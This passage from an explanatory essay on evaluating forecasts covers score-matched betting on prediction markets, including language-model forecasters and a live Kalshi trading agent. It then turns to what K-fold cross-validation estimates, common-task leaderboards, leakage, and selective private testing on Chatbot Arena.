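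| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Expected profit from buying one share | −0.70 | 0 | +0.70 |

The forecaster and the market are both badly wrong about outcome 3. The quadratic score, which extends the Brier score to several outcomes, adds up the squared errors. Against the true probabilities, the sum is 0.9176 for the forecaster and 0.98 for the market, so the forecaster is better by 0.0624.

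With several outcomes, a Kelly bettor divides all her wealth among them in proportion to the forecast. Each $1 buys 0.8 shares of outcome 1, 3.2 of outcome 2 and 0.4 of outcome 3. These shares pay $0.72 on average (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), a loss of $0.28.

The bet that matches the quadratic score is $2(p-q)$ shares of each outcome, which here is −0.32, 0.44 and −0.12. A negative number means betting against the outcome. The expected profit is 0.32 × 0.70 − 0.12 × 0.70 = 0.14.

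The forecaster correctly believes that outcome 1 is overpriced but wrongly believes the same of outcome 3. The gap between forecast and price is 0.16 for outcome 1 and 0.06 for outcome 3, so the matched bet gains more on outcome 1 than it loses on outcome 3. Kelly betting in effect divides each gap by the price. This gives 0.2 for outcome 1 and 0.6 for outcome 3, so the Kelly bettor bets three times as heavily on the wrong opinion as on the right one.

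A line of algebra shows where the 0.14 comes from. Let $o$ be a list with a 1 for the outcome that occurs and 0 for the others. Expanding $\lVert o-p\rVert^2 = \lVert (o-q)-(p-q)\rVert^2$ and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{2(p-q)\cdot(o-q)}_{\text{profit}} = \underbrace{\lVert o-q\rVert^2-\lVert o-p\rVert^2}_{\text{score advantage}} + \underbrace{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}_{\text{squared distance}}$$

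In the example, the profit of 0.14, before trading costs, is the sum of the average score advantage, 0.0624, and the squared distance between forecast and price, 0.0776. The squared distance is never negative, so a forecaster with a score advantage always has a positive expected profit.

The formula also explains how forecaster B made money with a poor score. Her expected Brier score is 0.08 worse than the market's, but her forecast is 0.4 from the price, a squared distance of 0.16. Subtracting the 0.08 difference in scores from 0.16 gives an expected profit of 0.08 on a matched bet of 0.8 shares.

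### When an edge guarantees a profit

Gu and colleagues prove a similar result for every strictly proper score, meaning one for which the true probabilities are the only best forecast. Each such score has a convex function $G$, which gives the expected score of a forecast that is exactly right. The matched bet is the difference between the slopes of $G$ at the forecast and at the price, $\nabla G(p)-\nabla G(q)$. For the logarithmic score (log loss with the sign reversed), this is $\log p-\log q$. The expected profit is

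$$\text{score advantage} + D_G(q,p) - \text{liquidity loss}$$

$D_G(q,p)$ measures the disagreement between forecast and price, and for the quadratic score it is the squared distance. The liquidity loss is the extra amount a buyer pays because a large order pushes up the price. The paper's first theorem states that if the disagreement term is at least as large as the liquidity loss, any advantage in expected score gives a positive expected profit, whatever the true probabilities. In an older type of market, where an algorithm sets the prices, the two terms cancel and the profit equals the score advantage. Kalshi and Polymarket instead match buyers with sellers, so the terms can differ.

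The second theorem is that essentially no other rule offers this guarantee. The guarantee still holds if a bettor multiplies all her matched bets by the same number, or adds an equal number of shares of every outcome, since a set of one share of each costs $1 and always pays $1. A rule can also differ from the matched bet when the forecast is far from the price. But if it differs in any other way as the forecast approaches the price, then some combination of forecast, price and true probabilities gives the forecaster a better score but an expected loss, even without trading costs.

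The guarantee is only that the expected profit is positive, so another rule may earn more in a particular market. The guarantee also depends on the score. Gu and colleagues say the Kelly bettor loses because she treats the forecast as the truth, but the forecaster in that example beats the market only on the quadratic score. Her expected log loss is 2.73, against 2.09 for the market. Kelly betting turns each dollar into $p_y/q_y$ dollars when outcome $y$ occurs, so the average logarithm of wealth grows by exactly the forecaster's advantage in log loss. If that advantage is positive, the expected profit is too, before costs. This is consistent with the second theorem, because Kelly betting is almost the same as the logarithmic matched bet when forecast and price are close.

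For one yes/no event, the guarantee holds for any rule that buys the share the forecast favours. Over several events, bet sizes matter again, because a forecaster can be better on average and still be wrong about some of them. Suppose two events both have a price of 50%. The forecaster gives the first an 80% chance, which is correct, and the second a 55% chance when the truth is 10%. Her total expected Brier score over both events is better than the market's by 0.0475. Buying one share on each gains 0.30 on average on the first and loses 0.40 on the second. The matched bets are 0.6 and 0.1 shares, so they gain 0.18 on the first and lose only 0.04 on the second.

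### Tests on AI forecasts

Gu and colleagues tested the rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 language models (counting different prompts separately). They simulated trades at the prices on offer at the time, assuming that the trades didn't move those prices. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the money staked, with the score advantage and the disagreement term adding up to the return from matched bets:

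| Model | Score advantage | Disagreement | Return, matched bets | Return, equal bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | +8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | +3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 | −3.5 |

Five of the 18 had a better Brier score than the market. All five made between 26% and 39% with bets matched to that score, whereas equal bets on every market would have made them 2% to 9%. The other 13 returned between −7% and +17%, and for most of them matched bets were not clearly better than equal ones.

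Kelly betting wiped out 17 of the 18, but the test was probably unfair to the Kelly criterion and so is weak evidence against it. The paper's formula for the stake, $|p-q|/(1-q)$, is correct for YES shares, but the Kelly fraction for NO shares is $(q-p)/q$. If the price $q$ is 0.9 and the forecast $p$ is 0.6, the correct stake is a third of the bettor's wealth. The paper's formula gives three times her wealth, which was a possible stake because the simulation allowed borrowing.

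Forecasters with the same score can earn very different returns from the same betting rule. Gu and colleagues also created four artificial forecasters with equal Brier scores that disagreed with the market in different patterns. When all four were worse than the market by the same amount, matched bets lost between 30% and 77%.

A study of real trading decisions shows how much the rule can matter when the forecaster is poor. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, took one set of archived forecasts for Polymarket and replayed it under five trading rules:

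| Trading rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every favourable bet | 58 | −10.7% |
| Stake proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 where the gap is above 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 after several risk checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| A quarter of the Kelly stake after the same checks | 42 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The second rule is close to the matched bet for the quadratic score, and it did worst because the largest gaps were often the forecaster's largest mistakes. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which give no guarantee for a forecaster without an edge. The best rule made $131 on 42 trades, some still open, so its profit could easily be luck.

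### A month of live trading

Gu and colleagues also traded with real money on Kalshi, where one of them works in the research division. For 26 days in April and May 2026, a Gemini 3 agent checked the markets every two hours and adjusted its holdings towards the matched bet for the Brier score. It started with $200 and ended with $360.67 after paying $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%.

One of the agent's best trades was on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25. The market price implied a 66% chance, but the agent noticed that an order in the news dated from April 18, the day before the period began. It lowered its own forecast to 31%, bought NO shares and made $19.23.

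The agent traded in 129 markets, and leaving out its three best and three worst trades reduces the return to 24%. Gu and colleagues say the pilot was too small to establish a reliable profit, and that they wanted to see whether the method could work with real prices, fees and unfilled orders, which it did for a month. They didn't run another betting rule alongside it, so it's unclear how much of the profit came from matching the bets to the score. *Prediction Arena* (Wang et al., 2026) reports much worse results on Kalshi for six language models that chose their own trades with $10,000 each. They lost between 16% and 31% in 57 days.

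### Other decisions

A trader in a prediction market can buy a fraction of a share, but the road manager from earlier sections must either send out the lorries or not. A forecast with a smaller error can therefore still lead her to the wrong choice.

Suppose she could grit any part of the network, with costs and benefits in proportion. She might normally grit half of it, adjusting that amount in proportion to the gap between the forecast and her threshold of 20%. The threshold would then correspond to the market price. By the same algebra, any forecaster with a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 20% would save her money compared with always gritting half. If the forecasts are calibrated, she would save more by gritting the whole network when the forecast is above 20% and none of it when the forecast is below, but a better Brier score alone doesn't guarantee that this all-or-nothing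 rule will save anything.

If she can't change the rule, she can still score forecasters by her own losses, as the shop could when choosing how much to order. It helps to report both that figure and the Brier score. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that researchers report probability scores, returns and trading costs separately, so that readers can tell whether a poor result came from the forecast or the bet.

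## What K-fold cross-validation estimates

After choosing a loss, a decision maker still has to estimate a model's expected loss from data. A model usually looks too good on the cases used to fit it, but setting aside a large test set leaves fewer cases for fitting. K-fold cross-validation is the usual compromise. It uses every case for both fitting and testing, but never tests a model on a case used to fit it.

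### The procedure and its two uses

Suppose an analyst has records for 1,000 winter nights and chooses K = 10. The steps are:

1. Divide the nights at random into ten groups, or folds, of 100.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the model to the other 900 nights.
3. Use that model to make a prediction for each of the 100 nights in the remaining fold.
4. Do the same for each of the other nine folds, so that every night has one held-out prediction.
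5. Score the 1,000 predictions and average the scores.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\text{CV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S\big(f^{-k(i)}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f^{-k(i)}$ is the model fitted without the fold that contains case $i$, and $S$ is the score. Most researchers choose 5 or 10 folds. If K equals the number of cases, the method is called leave-one-out. The ten models are normally only for testing, and the analyst then fits a final model to all 1,000 nights.

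Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, distinguish two uses of cross-validation. An analyst can estimate the error of a model chosen beforehand, or compare several candidates and keep the one with the lowest estimated error. Dominitz and Manski quote Taddy's 2019 account of the second use, in which the analyst deploys the model with the best average score.

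The best of many scores is partly luck, so it is a poor estimate of the winning predictor's error. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, fitted random forests to 1,965 datasets with up to 100 random seeds, the numbers that start the random part of the fitting. No seed is better than another in the long run, yet reporting the best of 100 instead of the average raised the reported area under the ROC curve (AUC) by 0.026.

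Analysts can avoid this by nesting one cross-validation inside another. The inner folds choose the model, and the outer folds score the whole procedure, including the choice. Nesting takes a lot of computing. Twenty candidates with five inner and five outer folds require 505 fits, by a formula in Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer's *Model validation in machine learning* (2026).

### Which loss the folds average

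Analysts usually average squared error or the misclassification rate, but $S$ can be any score. To estimate decision loss, they turn each held-out prediction into an action and average the losses:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(a(f^{-k(i)}(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $a(\cdot)$ is the user's rule for acting, such as gritting when the chance of ice is above 20%. The held-out predictions stay the same, so an analyst who has stored them can calculate the road manager's and the fruit grower's losses in seconds, without refitting the model.

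The choice of measure often changes which model performs better. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets using six common measures, and on 31 of the datasets the better model depended on the measure.

Cross-validation can also average measures that can't be computed for a single case. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) considers a rule that recommends a drug to some patients. Nobody can observe how one patient would have done both with and without the drug. But if the data come from a randomised trial, the analyst can look at the held-out patients for whom the rule recommends the drug and compare those who received it with those who didn't. Averaging the difference in their outcomes over many splits estimates how much the drug helps the patients the rule selects.

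Estimates of decision loss are often noisier than estimates of accuracy, especially when costly mistakes are rare. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. In the first section's town of 1,000, the test's 41 false alarms did 41 units of harm and its one missed illness did 100. If these were cross-validated results, the error rate would be 4.2% with a standard error of 0.6 points, and the loss would be 141 units with a standard error of 100. The one missed illness accounts for most of the loss, and a second would have raised the estimate to 241.

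Comparisons between models have a related problem when few cases lie near the threshold. Suppose two frost models lead the road manager to the same action on 980 of 1,000 nights. On the other 20, model A's forecast is above her threshold of 20% and model B's is below it. Ice forms on 6 of those 20 nights, so gritting saves 4 units on each of the 6 and wastes 1 unit on each of the 14 dry nights. Model A is better by 10 units, but the standard error of the difference is also about 10. If ice had formed on only 4 of the 20 nights, the models would have tied.

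Averaging the loss over a range of plausible thresholds uses more nights in the comparison, and the Brier score uses every night. Both measures usually vary less than the loss at a single threshold, but neither is exactly what this manager wants to know.

### Whose error it is

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) proved in *Cross-validation* that for ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, cross-validation tracks the average error over all possible training sets, not the error of the model fitted to the training set at hand. A researcher comparing fitting methods wants that average, but a hospital about to install a fitted model wants to know that model's error.

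For example, suppose the lowest temperature on winter nights is normally distributed with a mean of 0°C and a variance of 2.5, and the model forecasts the average low of five past nights.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lows on the five nights (°C) | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Fitted forecast (°C) | 0 | 1 |
| True expected squared error | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Leave-one-out estimate | 3.125 | 3.125 |

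The second sample happens to be a degree too warm, which makes its forecast worse. But its held-out nights and the forecasts for them are both a degree higher, so the held-out errors are the same as in the first sample. Nothing in the data shows that all five nights were unusually warm. The average true error over all possible samples of five nights is 3.0, and both estimates are close to that. They are slightly too high because each fold's model uses four nights instead of five. Models fitted to less data are usually a little worse, so cross-validation tends to overstate error.

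The proof extends this argument to linear models with many inputs. It assumes that the true relationship is linear, with independent, normally distributed noise of constant variance.

- The true error of the fitted model depends on the outcomes only through the fitted coefficients.
- The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted values. Adding any linear function of the inputs to all the outcomes shifts every fold's predictions by the same amount and leaves the held-out errors unchanged. The fitted values are a linear function of the inputs, so subtracting them doesn't change the estimate either, and only the residuals remain.
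- By a classical result, the coefficients and the residuals are independent once the inputs are fixed.

For a given set of inputs, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's true error. Bates and colleagues point out that cross-validating a second dataset, with the same inputs but new outcomes, would be just as informative about the first model.

This distinction matters more when fitted models differ more from one sample to the next. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the data grow, the models become nearly identical and the distinction is negligible. It matters more when there are many inputs relative to the number of cases. The theorem covers only ordinary least squares with squared error, but in simulations with logistic regression, the estimate was also only weakly related to the fitted model's own error.

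Someone who needs the error of one particular model can test it on cases not used to build it, and then use it without refitting. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) starts with a single train-test split and uses repeated cross-validation to make the estimate more precise.

### How sure the estimate is

Bates and colleagues simulated datasets of 90 cases with 1,000 features each, only four of which affected a yes/no outcome. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and used the usual standard error to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the misclassification rate. The interval should have missed the true rate 10% of the time, but it missed 31% of the time. It would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%.

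The usual standard error treats the 90 errors as independent, but each case also helps to fit the models that predict the others. If $v$ is the variance of one case's error, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{v}{n}\left[1 + \left(\frac{n}{K}-1\right) r_{\text{same}} + \left(n-\frac{n}{K}\right) r_{\text{other}}\right]$$

where $r_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between the errors of two cases in the same fold and $r_{\text{other}}$ the correlation for two cases in different folds. With 90 cases and ten folds, the multipliers are 8 and 81, so tiny correlations add up. In the simulation, the true variance was about 2.65 times the usual estimate, which takes an average correlation of less than 0.02. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of this variance from a single run of cross-validation.

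Roth found a larger shortfall on real data. Across roughly 1,800 datasets, 95% intervals from five-fold cross-validation contained the reference value only 55% of the time. Dependence between folds probably explains only part of the shortfall. The reference value was also an estimate, computed from a held-out half of each dataset, and the intervals used a multiplier that is too small for five scores. Correcting the multiplier raised coverage to 70%.

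Bates and colleagues' remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but it measures uncertainty instead of choosing a model. The analyst sets one fold aside, cross-validates on the other nine, then fits a model to all nine and scores it on the held-out fold. The squared gap between the two results shows how far off cross-validation was. Part of that gap is noise from the held-out fold's small size, so the analyst subtracts an estimate of the noise. Averaging over all the folds and many random divisions gives the mean squared error of cross-validation, which sets the width of the interval.

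In a close variant of the first simulation, this reduced the share of misses from 28% to 13% and made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide. But one division into ten folds takes 100 fits instead of 10, and Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) aims to reduce the computation for one family of models.

Repeating ordinary cross-validation with new random folds takes much less computation, but it measures the wrong variation. As O'Connell and Speiser (2026) explain in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, the spread of the results shows how much they depend on the division into folds, not how much they would change with a new sample of cases.

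Under their theory, the usual standard error is about right in large samples when the score is the same smooth loss that the analyst minimised to fit the model. When the score is a different loss, the standard error generally leaves out the effect of refitting the model to a new sample. In their simulation with the Brier score, the missing part was 45% of the variance. Analysts seldom fit models by minimising the user's decision loss, so the usual standard error of average decision loss is often unreliable even with plenty of data.

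### How many folds to use

More folds leave more data for fitting, so each fold's model is closer to the final one. O'Connell and Speiser show that, to a first approximation, the variance of K-fold cross-validation doesn't depend on K, and that leave-one-out usually has the lowest variance. This contradicts the traditional objection that more folds make the estimate more variable because the training sets overlap more. The AUC is an exception because it is calculated by comparing ill people with healthy ones, and ordinary cross-validation makes those comparisons only within a fold, so more folds mean fewer comparisons.

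These results assume that the separate effects of individual cases account for most of the variance. The majority rule, which ignores the features and always predicts the more common label in the training data, shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so the rule's true error is always 50%, and a sample of 100 has exactly 50 heads and 50 tails. Leaving out a head makes tails the majority, so the rule predicts tails and is wrong. Leaving out a tail makes it predict heads, which is also wrong. The leave-one-out estimate of its error is therefore 100%.

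An exact tie has a probability of only 8%, but it raises the typical (root mean square) error of leave-one-out to 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for a fresh test set of 100 cases. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) show in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* that using three folds would bring the error for this rule back to the same order as a fresh test set's. They also find that the best K depends on the problem, since another method, which learns a linear function and is sensitive to losing even a little data, does best with as many folds as possible.

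Their 2026 paper shows that the problem extends beyond the majority rule. For any classification method that minimises training errors, and any K, there is some population for which the mean squared error of cross-validation is at least of order $\sqrt{K}/n$, compared with $1/n$ for a fresh test set of $n$ cases. With 5 or 10 folds, $\sqrt{K}$ is about 2 or 3, so the result matters mainly when there are very many folds and the model is unstable. A decision rule may be unstable in this way if many predicted probabilities lie close to the threshold, because a small change in the model then changes many actions.

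McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, treat the choice of K as a decision that trades the accuracy of the fitted models against the certainty of the test. Their method requires the analyst to assume how noisy the outcomes are, and different assumptions can change K and the chosen model. A simple precaution is to try both 5 and 10 folds. If they select different models, the data probably don't clearly favour either model.

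### Which population the folds represent

All the folds come from the same dataset, so cross-validation estimates performance on new cases from the population that produced it. Wald's framework instead requires computing the expected loss across samples from each population that might be the true one. If the climate warms or a hospital changes its referral policy after the data end, no fold contains cases from after the change. Dominitz and Manski quote Taddy's remark that machine learning is basically limited to predicting "a future that looks mostly like the past".

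Random folds can even hide differences that are present in the data. Suppose a council has records from 50 road sites. Half the sites freeze on 90% of winter nights and half on 10%, and only a site's identity shows which kind it is. With random folds, the training data include other nights from every site, so a model can learn which sites usually freeze and be 90% accurate. On a new road, it would do no better than chance. Even if the model correctly gave a 50% chance of ice there and the road manager gritted every night, her average loss would double from 0.25 to 0.5 a night.

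The remedy is to hold out whole units of the kind that will be new when the model is used. If the model will be used on new roads, each fold should contain all the nights from some of the sites. For a medical model, the units might be patients or hospitals. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the sample size is 30. Repeating a random split of the 600 segments makes the estimate more stable, but it is still an estimate of accuracy on new segments from the same people.

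If the model will predict the future, the test cases should come after the training cases. The analyst fits the model to the first few winters, tests it on the next, adds that winter to the training data and repeats the process.

On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, Roth found that random folds gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average than time-ordered tests with training sets of the same size. The gap was positive on only 8 of the 14, and much of the average came from a sample of credit card fraud data, where it was 0.12. There was almost no gap on 92 sets of currency prices, which Roth expected to have no usable pattern over time. Roth tested grouped data on only one dataset, of clicks on advertisements, where the gap was 0.01.

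These averages are small, but the AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. If ice became twice as common everywhere, the AUC could stay the same while the forecasts became too low for the road manager to grit when she should.

Grouped and time-ordered splits can only test a model on kinds of change already present in the data. Leaving out each of five hospitals in turn shows how well the model performs across differences like those among the five, but five results are too few to show how widely hospitals vary. They also provide little evidence of how it would perform at a hospital in another country, or at one that starts using a new scanner.

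### A checklist for a good result

Suppose random ten-fold cross-validation gives a frost model an accuracy of 94%.

| Conclusion | Does the 94% support it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| This fitting method averages about 94% on similar data | Yes, if the analyst didn't pick the model for its score and the nights are effectively independent | An outer set of folds if the analyst compared several models |
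| This method is more accurate than another | Only if the other did clearly worse on the same folds | The difference between them and its uncertainty |
| The final fitted model is 94% accurate | Roughly, if there are many nights for each parameter | A test of that exact model on untouched nights |
| The usual 95% interval is reliable | Not necessarily, especially with few nights and many features | Nested cross-validation or a large separate test set |
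| The road manager should use the model | No | Her loss on the held-out predictions, compared with gritting always or never |
| It will work on new roads | No | Folds that hold out whole sites, then a trial on new roads |
| It will work next winter | No | Time-ordered tests, then monitoring for changes |

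## What shared test sets and leaderboards show

In cross-validation, the person who builds a model usually also tests it and reports the result. The **common task framework** hands the testing to someone else. Dominitz and Manski quote a description by the statistician David Donoho, who lists three ingredients:

- a public training set, which gives the features and the correct class for each case
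- competitors, who all use it to build a rule that predicts the class
- a referee, who runs each rule on hidden test data and reports its accuracy

If the hidden cases are a random part of the same data, a shared test is an ordinary held-out test, except that competitors can't see the answers. The organisers can also take the hidden cases from another place or a later period.

### From machine translation to the Netflix prize

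In the 1960s the engineer J. R. Pierce reviewed American research on machine translation and concluded that its admired theories produced poor translations. Funding almost disappeared for decades. When the US defence research agency DARPA returned to the field in the late 1980s, it gave all the teams a common task, and the standards agency NIST scored them on hidden test data. DARPA later used similar contests for identifying speakers, matching fingerprints and reading printed text.

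Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, credit the linguist Mark Liberman with naming the idea. He observed that scores in these contests often improve by a steady percentage until they reach a limit set by the quality of the data. An error rate that fell by 10% a year, for example, would drop from 20% to about 7% in ten years.

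The best-known contest began in 2006, when Netflix offered $1 million for an algorithm that could predict which films customers would like at least 10% better than its own system, Cinematch. According to INFORMS's *The sport of data science* (2012), several thousand entries came from more than 100 countries, and a team won three years later. The referee ranked entries by the squared error of their predicted star ratings.

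Netflix never used the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize. Lower squared error doesn't always help a customer choose a film. If a model correctly lowers its prediction for a bad film from two stars to one, its squared error falls, but Netflix wouldn't have recommended the film anyway.

### Breiman's criterion and Cox's reply

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) claimed that accuracy on test sets is the criterion of a good model, a lesson he drew from 13 years as a consultant. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a model of how the data arose and then checked its fit. The other 2%, including him, treated the process that produced the data as unknown and judged a model by its predictions.

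In one of his projects, he trained a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which are cheap to measure. He used 25,000 compounds for training and another 5,000 for testing. The tree was 95% accurate both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. Because he reported the two figures separately, a user could work out the expected loss for any share of compounds containing chlorine and any losses assigned to the two kinds of error.

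Another project tried to predict dangerous ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. At the highest alert, schools kept children off playgrounds and government workers were told not to drive to work. Breiman had seven years of data on more than 450 weather variables, and kept the last two years for testing. He called the project a failure because the final predictor gave too many false alarms. In practice, he judged it by one kind of mistake and its effects on the city.

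In his reply to Breiman, Cox allowed that a "black-box" approach might be better than explicit modelling when the new cases closely resemble the data. His objection, which Breiman accepted, concerned predictions under quite different conditions. Cox was also suspicious of formal model-selection methods that ignore the broader purpose of the work.

Breiman wrote that his theory needed only one assumption, that the data were independent draws from an unknown distribution. Dominitz and Manski suspect he meant the distribution the predictions were for. If the data come from another distribution, a test set can be fair to every competitor and still hardly resemble the cases a user will face.

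### What a referee prevents

A referee who withholds the test answers makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves. Kutz and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on a noisy curve 1,000 times, changing only its random starting values. The training inputs ran from 20 to 40 and the test inputs from 0 to 50. All the runs fitted the training data about equally well, but a run's typical test error ranged from about 29 to 185 and averaged 67. A researcher who knew the test answers could retrain until a good result appeared and report an error less than half the average.

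Researchers can also make mistakes without choosing which results to report. **Leakage** happens when a model benefits in testing from information it wouldn't have in real use. For example, an analyst might use all the data to select the most useful features and only then set some cases aside for testing. The outcomes of the test cases have already influenced the model, so the test is too easy.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. All of those results failed to reproduce because of leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better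 than logistic regression.

Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a standard sheet explaining why their test is free of leakage. A referee who tested the models on hidden data would also catch many of these errors, because a model that had relied on the test answers would do worse without them.

Scoring predictions on hidden data doesn't detect leakage in the contest's own data. Suppose an organiser's frost data include the number of gritting lorries sent out each night. Every competitor can use that number to predict ice and will score very well on the hidden nights. But the road manager won't have it when she needs a forecast, because she won't yet have decided how many lorries to send.

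Shared tests also let readers compare rival methods. If two teams choose their own data and measures, a reader can't tell whether the better result came from a better method or an easier test. Kutz and colleagues argue that this is still a problem in much of science and engineering, where researchers usually test their own algorithms on data whose answers they already know.

They propose a standing set of common tasks for these fields. It begins with six simulated systems, including a double pendulum and simple models of fluids and weather. Competitors receive ten training sets, submit predictions for nine test sets, and must share their code. Only the referee, the non-profit Sage Bionetworks, can see the test sets. Later tasks will use real data from areas such as robotics and smart buildings.

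The proposal tries to avoid some weaknesses of older contests. Each method receives several scores, covering tasks such as forecasting and coping with noisy or scarce data. Some tests also go beyond the conditions in the training data, which partly meets Cox's objection, though only for the changes the organisers thought to include. Kutz and colleagues add that a high score should not be the ultimate goal, since a promising new idea may at first lose to a method refined for 20 years.

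### What one score leaves out

A leaderboard can report accuracy correctly and still rank predictors in the wrong order for a user. This can happen when false alarms and misses do different amounts of harm, as with the two tests for a thousand people. It can also happen when the same kind of mistake matters much more in some cases than in others.

Suppose two frost models give no false alarms on a hidden test set, but both miss some icy nights:

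| | Misses on country lanes | Misses on motorways | Total mistakes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 10 | 40 | 230 |
| Model B | 50 | 2 | 52 | 90 |

The last column assumes that a miss does 1 unit of harm on a lane and 20 on a motorway. Model A would lead an accuracy leaderboard, although its misses do more than twice as much harm. The referee could correct this by weighting each case by its traffic, but only if the organisers had recorded it.

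The ranking also applies to only one test population. Adding mountain roads to a test set of lowland roads helps only if the referee reports results for each separately, because a model can have the best average over both and still be the worst on one.

### Many private tests, one public score

Repeated testing creates a different problem, because it can make the score wrong even for the test population. A well-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website that has ranked AI language models since 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

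$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_j-s_i)/400}}$$

A model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests between 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 private versions on the site in early 2025, while academic laboratories had none.

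Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to see how much luck could affect the scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

Real versions of a model differ, so choosing among them isn't only luck. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may be a true difference in quality, and a developer has good reason to release the better version. If the versions' true strengths vary as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is real. A new round of votes on the winner alone would, on average, remove the other half.

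The size of the total effect is uncertain. In one place, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, and in another they report about 100 points from testing only 10.

Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A company could therefore move up the leaderboard by training its model to suit the site's visitors without making it much better for anyone else.

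Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals. This is a reason to be cautious about their account of unfair treatment, but it is a mathematical fact that publishing only the best of several scores biases the result upward. The researchers recommend that the site publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

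### Did held-out testing produce the breakthroughs?

Dominitz and Manski argue that neither cross-validation nor common tasks can yield lessons that generalise. They want researchers to calculate expected loss across possible samples and populations instead. A reviewer of their paper objected that machine learning "has produced breakthroughs that would have been unimaginable 15 years ago", and listed examples.

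Dominitz and Manski agree that prediction in stable populations has improved remarkably, but see no reason to credit held-out testing. They attribute the improvement mainly to much more data, much faster computers and new methods, especially deep neural networks. In their view, the simplicity of held-out tests may have helped to promote the algorithms without improving them. They also worry that researchers publish only the successful tests, which could lead hospitals to adopt some algorithms too early.

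Kutz and colleagues agree with the reviewer. They cite Donoho's argument that common tasks were a primary cause of machine learning's success, and point to speech recognition, language processing and computer vision, which all used them heavily. The success of these fields is some evidence for the argument, but they also had plentiful data and outcomes that people could easily label, so it doesn't show how much the common tasks contributed. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* attributes much of the success to researchers' skill in turning new problems into pattern classification, or sorting cases into classes. This also made the problems suitable for shared tests.

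The two explanations are compatible. New methods were important, but researchers had to find out which of them worked, and they usually did so with held-out scores. The contests also supplied some of the data. The research on civil wars had modern methods and fast computers, but faulty testing made a lack of progress look like a large advance.

Dominitz and Manski have the stronger case when someone has to act on a particular model. A field can find better methods over thousands of comparisons even if many individual scores are misleading, because later work can correct the mistakes. A hospital that adopts one model for its own patients can't rely on that correction, and the success of image recognition is no evidence that the hospital's model strikes the right balance between false alarms and misses.

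### Scoring the decisions: the M6 competition

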